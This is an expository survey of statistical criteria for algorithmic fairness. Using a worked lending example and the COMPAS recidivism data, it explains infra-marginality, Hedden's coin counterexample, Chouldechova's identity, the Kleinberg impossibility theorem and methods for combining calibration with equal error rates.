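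In the lending example, group B's false negative rate of 50% is an average over repayers who score 0.8, all of whom get loans, and repayers who score 0.2, all of whom are refused. If the lender cuts loans to group A until its false negative rate is also 50%, an applicant from A who scores 0.8 goes from being certain of a loan to having a 62.5% chance of one, while an applicant from B with the same score is still certain of one.

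The group rate is the right estimate of a person's chance of being refused a loan if we know only that they belong to B and would repay. The lender knows more, so a defender of the premise has to explain why fairness should depend on the less informed estimate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a related objection, which is that error rates depend heavily on how risk is distributed within a group. If scores are calibrated, the number of repayers at each score is the score multiplied by the number of people who have it. The false negative rate is therefore

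(sum of score × people, over refused scores) / (sum of score × people, over all scores).

The false negative rate for group A is (0.2 × 500) / (0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 500) = 20%. For group B it is (0.2 × 800) / (0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 200) = 50%. The two calculations use the same scores and threshold and differ only in the number of people at each score.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. One common idea of equal treatment concerns only people at the margin, meaning the decision threshold. It requires that the least creditworthy people accepted from each group be equally creditworthy. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin. If another 200 people from B applied with scores of 0.8, and 160 of them would repay, B's false negative rate would fall from 50% to 33.3%, even though the lender had not changed how it treated anyone.

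Corbett-Davies and Goel use data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show how much this matters. A false positive here is a defendant whom a court would wrongly detain, which corresponds to the lender's wrongful refusal. The police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk and imagined a court that detained everyone with a risk of at least 25%.

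Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to exceed that threshold than white defendants who did not. Yet the estimates were about equally informative for both groups. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk estimate to a random reoffender than to a random non-reoffender. It was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

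The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates was to use thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these figures for the opposite groups, but that contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) The court would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20%, whom it would otherwise release. It would release black defendants with a risk of 30%, and if most violence happens within communities, other black people would suffer most of the resulting harm.

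Corbett-Davies and Goel also deliberately worsened the predictions for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving each merged group its average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57. At that point the court would be detaining black defendants almost at random, so equal error rates can result from poor predictions as well as good ones.

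This is strong evidence against treating an error-rate gap as a direct measure of bias, but it doesn't show that a single threshold is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that scores applicants only by their zip code. If black and white residents of each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated within both groups. The bank can still turn away many creditworthy black applicants by ignoring their incomes and credit histories. Comparing false negative rates could expose this strategy, which a calibration check would miss.

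The lender's original score is also less informative about group B, with an AUC (counting ties as half) of 0.72, compared with 0.80 in group A. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fair score should be about as well calibrated, and separate positive cases from negative ones about as well, in each group. It rejects the stronger demand that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. Even by this standard, the lender's model serves B worse, so infra-marginality does not fully answer B's complaint.

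### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a counterexample with no biased labels and no difference in base rates. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B at random. An algorithm reads each coin's label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It does not use the room, and no algorithm could be expected to predict better.

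Hedden chooses the coins below and supposes that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

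The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a nearly even chance of landing heads, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden thinks it is obvious that the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. The example violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers from the literature, all but calibration within groups, so he concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

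He accepts that a violation can still be evidence of unfairness. He also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, and says it may sometimes be right to use different thresholds for different groups, or to change the social conditions behind the scores.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that most real predictions are based on groups. The number on a coin describes that coin, while a loan applicant's score of 0.2 reflects what happened to other people with similar features. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a fairness criterion may be necessary for predictions based on groups even if it is unnecessary for predictions based on one individual. However, this distinction does not by itself answer Hedden's second version of the case, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts something like loan default from people's features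 and the people are then sent to the two rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, and it still seems odd to call the algorithm unfair to people because of their room.

A better reply is that race can affect income, schooling and credit history, whereas nobody's room affects which coin they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments that build on this difference. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant points out that a poor person who would repay may have no way to show it, because the evidence about them is mostly evidence of poverty. The 160 repayers whom the lender refuses in group B could be in that position, unlike the people in room B, whose coins already show everything there is to know.

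In another reply, Beigang proposes comparing only people who are alike in everything except their group. Matching the lender's applicants by score removes the gap, because the lender treats applicants with equal scores alike. Critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such matching makes sense for race or sex. If having fewer opportunities is part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, matching people on their opportunities removes some of what the comparison was meant to detect.

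Calibration, the one criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out, has critics too. Hedden defends it by arguing that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone, whatever their group. Hu replies that unless a score predicts perfectly, being calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, will leave it miscalibrated for some other grouping. Calibration for a few chosen groups therefore cannot ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone.

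Hedden's example refutes the claim that fairness requires equal false negative rates between every pair of groups. A defender of the criterion can limit it to groups whose members' scores reflect a history of disadvantage. The argument then depends on facts about that history and about how much better the predictions could be, and these facts cannot be read from the error rates alone.

### Hellman's defence of error rates as evidence

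In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) gives error rates this more modest role. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. For example, a doctor may be almost certain that a baby does not have rabies and still order treatment, because missing a real case would be fatal. The right decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is, and a decision-maker should weigh those harms in the same way for every group.

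Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the lending example, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B. The lender's mistakes in B are much more often wrongful refusals than its mistakes in A, as if it cared less about refusing people in B who would repay.

The lender applies the same prices to both groups, and the ratios differ because risk is distributed differently in each. Hellman accepts that this can happen. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, she explains that the ratio depends on base rates, so a difference suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair. The difference is a reason to check whether the data are biased or whether the decisions compound an earlier injustice.

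Her argument supports equal opportunity only indirectly, because equal false negative rates can still leave her ratio unequal between the groups. If the lender cuts loans to A until both false negative rates are 50%, the ratio is 0.25 for A and 0.12 for B. If it instead lends more to B until both rates are 20%, the ratio is 1 for A and 3.1 for B, which reverses the apparent bias.

Differences in error rates do not show why a system fails, but they have led researchers to look for the causes and find faults that could be fixed. The encyclopedia entry describes how Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial facial analysis systems were less accurate for women and darker-skinned people, and least accurate for dark-skinned women. They traced this to training data that contained too few such faces. Other researchers later found that many of the training images showed celebrities, and that the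 systems had learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was female, which worked less well for ordinary women.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Like Hellman, Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors cause in different groups. If a mistake harms members of one group more, that group's threshold should change to reflect this. The lender could use this approach to work out how much a loan to a B repayer would have to be worth to justify lending to people who score 0.2. With a loss of $700 per default, it would have to be worth $2,800, compared with the $300 the bank earns. Someone who wants the lender to reach equality by lending more in B has to defend a figure of about that size or justify the loans some other way.

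### Levelling down

Even if all three premises hold, the lender can meet the criterion by approving fewer applicants from A, which helps nobody in B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Heidari and colleagues discuss an alternative that some egalitarians prefer, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. This max-min rule allows inequality if it benefits the worst-off group, and never requires making another group worse off when the worst-off group would gain nothing. If the rule is applied to false negative rates alone, the lender can satisfy it trivially by accepting everyone, which reduces every rate to zero, so the rule needs a second condition, such as a limit on losses. If the lender must at least break even, it can spend its $70,000 profit on loans to 140 of B's low scorers, of whom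 28 would repay. B's false negative rate then falls to 41.3%, and A's stays at 20%.

A simpler alternative is a one-sided limit, which sets a maximum false negative rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a maximum of 45%, the lender can keep its decisions for A unchanged and accept a random tenth of B's low scorers. Its profit falls to $30,000, and overall accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 74.4% when it equalises the rates by cutting loans to A. The lender cannot meet this limit by treating A's repayers worse, but someone has to justify choosing 45%, whereas requiring equal rates seems to avoid the need to choose a number.

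Neither alternative guarantees that the extra loans help the people who get them. Of the 80 additional borrowers in B under the 45% limit, 64 would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers who default also suffer, through fees and damaged credit, so lending too freely can hurt the group it was meant to help. They accept exceptions to their preferred single threshold, since different lending standards for different groups might, for example, improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

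Better information can avoid the dilemma. Suppose records of rent payments let the lender identify 120 of B's 800 low scorers, 96 of whom would repay. Those 120 would score 0.8, and the score of the other 680 would fall to about 0.09. If the lender kept its threshold, B's false negative rate would drop from 50% to 20%, the same as A's. Nobody in A would lose a loan, and profit would rise by $12,000.

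Hardt and colleagues argue in the criterion's favour that it gives lenders a reason to look for information that improves their predictions, since the lender bears the cost of the gap in error rates until it predicts better. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the gap is a poor guide to where information is lacking, because in Broward County the error rates differed although the predictions were about equally informative. Hellman also thinks that greater accuracy is the most promising way to make algorithms fairer. She adds that it may require a model to use race or sex, because a feature such as unstable housing may predict an outcome well in one group and badly in another. She argues that American law is less restrictive on this point than many designers think, since they assume it forbids the practice.

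## Why equal error rates and calibration exclude each other when base rates differ

When base rates differ between groups, a lender's scores cannot both be calibrated in each group and give equal error rates across groups, unless they predict every outcome perfectly. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, proved versions of this result in 2016, during a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

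### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether the police arrested them again within two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

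"Positive" here again means reoffending, so a false positive corresponds to a repayer whom the lender refuses.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
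| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, since people with such scores reoffended about equally often in both groups.

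Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar defence based on calibration. They found that 35% of black and 29% of white defendants in the low category reoffended, compared with 56% and 53% in the medium category and 75% and 73% in the high one. The rates for the two groups were similar but not equal, and the gap was largest in the low category. After they controlled for score, age and sex, race was no longer a statistically significant predictor of rearrest.

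Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk levels into two. But when they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. They also objected that the makers of COMPAS had designed its reoffending scales for people on probation, not people awaiting trial. That is a reason to question how Broward County used the tool, but the county did use it for people awaiting trial.

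ProPublica's two-year file should have included only people whom the reporters could follow for two years, but it mistakenly included another 998 people who were scored later and had reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, estimates that leaving them out lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates of 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high, and so are the PPVs. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false negative rates barely change and the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, stay the same.

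Chouldechova reanalysed data on the 6,150 black and white defendants in the table to show how the finding could affect sentences. Suppose a court gave low scorers no prison time and everyone else a year. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants would then spend an average of 2.6 months longer in prison than white defendants. Among those who did, the difference would be 2.4 months. Serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap, since Chouldechova still found a considerable difference in false positive rates among people with few prior offences who were charged with minor ones.

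### Chouldechova's identity

Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova showed that their figures are linked by an equation that holds for any classifier. If p is a group's base rate, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Each factor on the right is a ratio of counts from the confusion matrix:

- p / (1 − p), the odds of a positive label, is (TP + FN) / (FP + TN).
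- (1 − PPV) / PPV is FP / TP.
- 1 − FNR is TP / (TP + FN).

When the three are multiplied, TP + FN and TP cancel. This leaves FP / (FP + TN), which is the false positive rate.

In the lending example, where a positive is someone who would repay, the lender's original rule gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for group B, as expected.

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so they cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate all at once. The one exception is a classifier that makes no false positives, such as a lender that lends only to people who are certain to repay. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

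Under this identity, a classifier can still have equal PPVs and equal false negative rates. The lender achieves this by cutting loans to group A, as described earlier. The false positive rates are then 12.5% and 5.9%, and their ratio equals the ratio of the two groups' odds of repaying.

For COMPAS, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If the PPVs and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate would therefore have been 63% higher for black defendants. It was actually 91% higher, because their lower false negative rate widened the difference more than their slightly higher PPV narrowed it. Base rates account for much of the disparity that ProPublica found. With equal PPVs, the false positive rates could have matched only if COMPAS had rated white reoffenders high risk 1.63 times as often as black reoffenders.

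Northpointe's defence also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If not reoffending is treated as the positive outcome, the PPV becomes the share of low scorers who did not reoffend, which was 65% for black defendants and 71% for white defendants. The tool was further from parity on this measure than on the one Northpointe chose.

Calibration avoids this problem because it covers every score, but calibrated scores do not always produce equal PPVs. Chouldechova treated calibration as if it guaranteed equal PPVs in a short version of the paper from October 2016, and corrected this in the February 2017 version. The identity alone therefore does not show that calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

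### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores instead of error rates. Balance for the positive class requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in every group. Balance for the negative class requires the same of people with a negative label. The lender's scores fail both conditions, because repayers' scores average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and defaulters' scores average 0.32 and 0.24.

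By the theorem, a score can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs only a few lines. The 500 people in group A who score 0.8 include 400 repayers, and their scores also add up to 400. Calibration guarantees the same match at every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of positive labels, and its average score equals its base rate p. If y is the average score of its positives and x the average score of its negatives, then

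p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

For group A this is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5. For group B it is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.235 = 0.32.

If the score is also balanced for both classes, x and y are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(p of A − p of B) × (y − x) = p of A − p of B.

If the base rates differ, the average score of positives must exceed the average score of negatives by 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this is possible only if every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

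A score can meet all three conditions in either exceptional case. A perfect score always meets them, and when base rates are equal, so does an uninformative score that assigns everyone the base rate.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. It covers yes-or-no decisions too, if each decision is treated as a score equal to the share of positives among the people who receive it.

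The equation for a single group can be rearranged as

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

This equation closely resembles Chouldechova's identity. The quantity 1 − y is the generalised false negative rate, which is 0.32 for the lender's group A and 0.50 for group B. The average score of the negatives, x, corresponds to the false positive rate. The equation allows a calibrated score to equalise one of these quantities across the groups, but not both.

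Allowing small violations of the conditions helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must be nearly perfect unless the base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the lender kept its scores calibrated and accepted a gap of up to 5 points in each average. A's repayers would then have to average at least 0.86, well above their present 0.68, and few lenders can predict repayment that well.

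### Changing the base rates

The theorem takes base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* studies what happens if people choose their behaviour partly in response to the classifier. In its model, an institution first equalises both error rates by making some decisions at random. It then changes the stakes of the decision, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups comply equally often. The groups now have the same error rates and the same base rate, so by Chouldechova's identity their PPVs are equal too.

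The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. If a good credit rating earned a discount on future loans, for example, the lender might have to offer group B a bigger discount than group A. The paper compares this to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income. The approach also depends on people having control over the outcome. A bigger discount may persuade someone to keep up their payments, but it cannot help a borrower who defaults after losing their job.

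### An accounting identity for unfairness

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some unfairness must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin give an equation for the amount. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the whole population, so it may be miscalibrated within groups.

Their equation adds up three kinds of gap between the groups: in the average score of positives, in the average score of negatives, and in how often people with the same score have a positive label. It gives more weight to a gap if it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them. For positives, the weight is the share of the population with a positive label, multiplied by b × (1 − b), where b is group B's share of those people. The other weights work in the same way. The equation is

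weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (B's share of positives − B's share of negatives).

The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between score and label, is 0.16 for the lender. A lower value means a more accurate score. Group B accounts for 39.0% of repayers and 57.6% of defaulters, so the right side is 0.16 × (0.390 − 0.576) = −0.030. The table breaks down the left side.

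| | Gap, B minus A | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of repayers | −0.18 | 0.41 × 0.390 × 0.610 = 0.098 | −0.0176 |
| Average score of defaulters | −0.085 | 0.59 × 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.144 | −0.0122 |
| Repayment rate at the same score | 0 | (does not matter) | 0 |

A negative number means that the gap disfavours group B. Elzayn and Goldin call the total the "total unfairness budget".

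The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A covariance is always the sum of two parts, one from within categories, such as people with the same score, and one from differences between the categories' averages.

1. Split the covariance of label and group by score. The part within scores is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the average label at each score is the score itself, so the other part is the covariance of score and group.
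2. Split the covariance of score and group by label. The part within labels is the weighted imbalance. The other part equals the variance of the score times the difference between B's share of positives and its share of negatives.
3. The covariance of label and group equals the variance of the label times that same difference. Imbalance and miscalibration therefore add up to the difference multiplied by (variance of label − variance of score). For a calibrated score, the expression in brackets is the mean squared error. For the lender it is 0.242 − 0.082 = 0.16.

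Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If all the gaps are zero, the right side must be zero. Then either the score makes no errors or B makes up the same share of the positives as of the negatives, which happens only when base rates are equal.

A lender could remove the gaps in average score by giving every applicant a score of 0.41, the repayment rate for both groups combined. Repayers would then have the same average score in both groups, and so would defaulters. But applicants with that score would have a 50% chance of repaying in A and a 32% chance in B. The mean squared error would rise to 0.242, and the total in the identity would rise to −0.045, all of it from miscalibration.

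Better information brings the total closer to zero. The rent records described earlier, which let the lender identify 120 good prospects among B's low scorers, would move it from −0.030 to −0.025. The gap between the two groups' repayers would fall from 18 points to 2, but the gap between their defaulters would grow from 8 points to 16, because the records would also lower the scores of most people in B who would default. Elzayn and Goldin's description of accuracy and fairness as complements therefore holds for the total but not for each part of it.

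The total can also be small when the gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so the total is zero. Yet the average score in room B is about 17 points lower than in room A for people whose coins land heads, and about 17 points higher for people whose coins land tails. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the cancelling is arithmetic and does not make the gaps acceptable. A regulator who cares about the largest gap has to measure it separately.

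The same equation applies to a classifier if the gap in true positive rates is multiplied by the difference in outcome rates between accepted and refused people. Applicants the lender accepts repay 80% of the time, and those it refuses would repay 20% of the time, a difference of 0.6. Its opportunity difference of 30 points enters the equation as 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, the same as the gap in repayers' average scores.

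### What fairness methods did to the total

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets. They trained four standard types of model on a growing number of features and recalibrated the scores each time. As accuracy improved, the total fell almost exactly as predicted. Since the identity is a theorem, the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms well from samples of ordinary size.

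In more informative tests, they ran several fairness methods from two widely used software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. They also tended to lower accuracy, which made the total larger.

Elzayn and Goldin then trained models with a penalty for imbalance. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and the total increased. They also tried penalising only the gap among positives, which is the version closest to equal opportunity. On some datasets, the gap among negatives shrank too. On COMPAS, it reversed, so a group that had been worse off on that measure became better off. Someone who equalises false negative rates should therefore check what happens to people with negative labels.

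### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict does not always arise when the outcome can take many values. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and that these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender has one feature, which shows only whether the share will be above or below one half. The lender scores everyone above one half at 0.75 and everyone below at 0.25. Suppose also that 90% of the people above one half belong to group A and 90% of those below belong to group B, with no other link between group and repayment.

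On average, A's borrowers repay 70% of their loans and B's repay 30%. The score is far from perfect, since someone who scores 0.75 might repay anywhere from half of the loan to all of it. Yet people with the same score repay the same amount on average in both groups, and people who repay the same amount always have the same score. Elzayn and Goldin use this example, without the lending story, to show that a score can be both calibrated and balanced.

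The example works because the lender's errors cancel within each half of the range. Among borrowers above one half, the lender underestimates some and overestimates others, and group B makes up the same share of each. With a yes-or-no outcome, the lender can only underestimate positives and overestimate negatives, so the errors within each class can't cancel.

Elzayn and Goldin also give two conditions under which the conflict returns. The first is that a group's share of the population steadily rises or steadily falls as the outcome increases. The second is that people's average score never rises faster than the outcome. The example breaks the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint. Many real predictions change more gradually than the outcomes they predict, so a lender can't assume that its scores will avoid the conflict.

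### Longer lists of criteria

The results so far concern particular combinations of criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. The theorem's name comes from the game's slogan about catching every creature.

In the theorem, a criterion is a comparison between two groups' averages. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones. Suppose everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of another group earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. The groups have the same average income, but different shares of them earn over $60,000. The theorem generalises this to any two groups whose features have different distributions. If the groups satisfy every criterion on a finite list, there is always another criterion that they fail.

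The proof treats the difference between the two distributions as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion measures the vector's component in one direction. If every criterion on the list gives zero, the vector is orthogonal to all of those directions. But the vector is not zero, so a criterion that measures it along its own direction cannot give zero.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola also recover the earlier results by extending the list to every threshold. When base rates differ, a score must allow perfect prediction if it meets equalized odds at every threshold and each score value corresponds to the same rate of positives in both groups. The score does not have to equal that rate, so relabelling the scores does not avoid the conflict. They also cite a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that assumes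 even less. Each group's average score only has to miss its base rate by the same amount, because the shared error cancels when one group's equation is subtracted from the other's.

Their approximate version is too weak to be of much practical use. If a calibrated score meets the best m criteria for equalized odds, the average distance between score and label is at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × difference in base rates).

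With the lender's difference of 18 points, meeting 100 criteria guarantees an average distance of at most 0.55. The lender's existing scores have an average distance of 0.32, even though they don't satisfy equalized odds.

The theorem's standard is also very high, since a model counts as certified only if the two groups' features have identical distributions. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision. If a feature takes only a few values, a short list of criteria can rule out any difference. In their test on COMPAS data, the two most informative criteria captured so much of the difference between black and white defendants that the remainder was too small to measure.

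## Ways to combine calibration with equal false negative rates

When base rates differ, imperfect scores that are calibrated in each group can equalise the false negative rates or the false positive rates, but not both. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when equalising one of them is possible and found that doing so often has serious drawbacks. Later researchers have looked for methods with fewer drawbacks, each of which relies on an extra assumption or weakens one of the goals.

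### A line for each group

Pleiss and colleagues work with generalised error rates: the average of 1 − score among repayers (FNR) and the average score among defaulters (FPR). If a score is calibrated within a group with base rate p, both follow from its mean squared error in that group:

generalised FNR = mean squared error / p

generalised FPR = mean squared error / (1 − p)

Because the scores are calibrated, a share s of the people who score s would repay, and each of their scores is 1 − s below 1. The other 1 − s would default, and each of their scores is s above 0. Averaged over everyone with that score, each of the two errors is s × (1 − s), which is also the mean squared error at that score. Averaging this over everyone in the group and dividing by the group's share of repayers or defaulters gives the two rates.

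The lender's mean squared error is 0.16 in each group, so the generalised false negative rates are 0.32 in A and 0.50 in B, as before. The false positive rates are 0.32 in A and 0.235 in B.

The ratio between the two rates depends only on the base rate, so all of a group's calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin of a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false negative rate on the vertical axis. The line's slope is 1 for group A and about 2.1 for group B. A perfect score is at the origin. The trivial classifier, which gives everyone the group's base rate, is at the other end of the line, at (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.32, 0.68) for B. A more accurate score is closer to the origin, so both of its error rates are lower.

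Two groups have equal false negative rates if their points are at the same height, and equal false positive rates if one point is directly above the other. The groups can match on both only at the origin, where the lines cross. Pleiss and colleagues prove that the same holds for any two distinct weighted combinations of the error rates.

### Withholding information at random

Suppose the lender cannot improve its scores for group B. To match the generalised false negative rates, it then has to raise A's from 0.32 to 0.50. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking a random share α of group A and replacing those people's scores with A's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of A repays at A's base rate. The group's error rate moves along its line in proportion to α, so the share needed is

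α = (B's rate − A's rate) / (A's rate under the trivial classifier − A's rate).

For the lender this is (0.50 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32) = 1, so every member of A gets a score of 0.5 and the lender discards everything it knew about them. Equalising the false positive rates instead is no better, since everyone in B would have to get a score of 0.32.

| | Generalised FNR, A and B | Generalised FPR, A and B |
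|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.32, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.235 |
| Everyone in A scores 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.235 |
| Everyone in B scores 0.32 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.32, 0.32 |

Matching the false negative rates widens the gap in false positive rates from 8.5 points to 26.5. The effect on actual loans is worse, because a bank that breaks even at 0.7 would now refuse everyone in A, and its profit would fall from $70,000 to $20,000. The false negative rate of its decisions would be 100% in A and 50% in B, so generalised rates can be equal while opportunity in the original sense is very unequal.

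The share α cannot exceed 1. The method therefore works only if the worse-served group's error rate is no higher than the other group's would be under its trivial classifier. In terms of accuracy, the worse-served group's mean squared error must be at most

lower base rate × (1 − higher base rate).

This limit is the same for false negatives and false positives. For the lender, the limit is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, which equals its mean squared error, so α was 1 both times. With slightly less accurate scores, neither match would be possible.

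A better algorithm could not avoid these losses. B's scores are assumed to be as good as the lender can make them, so equality requires making A's worse. On A's line, a false negative rate of 0.50 means a false positive rate of 0.50 too. A different method might choose more carefully whose information to withhold, but it would make at least as many errors in total. Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution because it makes A's results worse without improving B's, and because it makes consequential decisions about individuals depend on chance.

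With better information about the worse-served group, the lender can withhold fewer scores from the other group. If it had the rent records described earlier, group B's generalised false negative rate would be 0.34, and the lender would have to withhold the scores of only 12% of group A.

### Income, heart disease and reoffending

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, with a different condition for each. On the Adult income data, they equalised the generalised false negative rates of women and men, so that a recruiter using the predictions would not underestimate one sex's salaries more than the other's. This was feasible, but it raised the overall error and widened the gap in false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing roughly equalised both error rates on the same data, but the predictions for women were no longer calibrated.

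The second dataset covered 906 adults, some of whom had heart disease, and the groups were middle-aged people and seniors. The condition was that both groups have the same average weighted error per person, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm. The original scores nearly met this condition, so the method changed little. Pleiss and colleagues say this was the only one of their experiments in which the approach looked viable, and warn that the two groups would still experience different kinds of error.

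The heart result is weaker evidence than it seems. For a calibrated score, the average amount of false negative error per person equals the average amount of false positive error, as shown above. The weights of three and one therefore only rescale the total, so the condition requires only equal mean squared error between groups. The lender's original scores meet it exactly, even though their generalised false negative rates differ, at 0.32 and 0.50.

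The third test used COMPAS, where a false positive again corresponds to a wrongful refusal. Pleiss and colleagues found it impossible to equalise the generalised false positive rates of black and white defendants. The rate for black defendants was so high that white defendants could not have matched it even if they had all received the white base rate as a score.

With the base rates in ProPublica's file, the accuracy limit would require such a tool to have a mean squared error of at most 0.394 × (1 − 0.514) = 0.19 for black defendants. Predicting the group's base rate for every black defendant would give an error of 0.25, and COMPAS did not improve on that enough to meet the limit. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a compromise, and that improving predictions for the group with the higher error rate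 would help most.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

Equal opportunity was originally a condition on decisions, which depend only on whether a score is above the cut-off. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) therefore require the score to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it.

They prove a simple test for whether a set of decisions could come from applying a given cut-off to calibrated scores. In each group, the share of people with a positive label must be at least the cut-off among those accepted and below it among those refused. In lending, for example, the test is necessary because applicants whose calibrated scores are all at least 0.7 must repay at least 70% of the time. It is sufficient because one can set each accepted applicant's score to the repayment rate of their group's accepted applicants,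 and each refused applicant's score to the rate of their group's refused ones.

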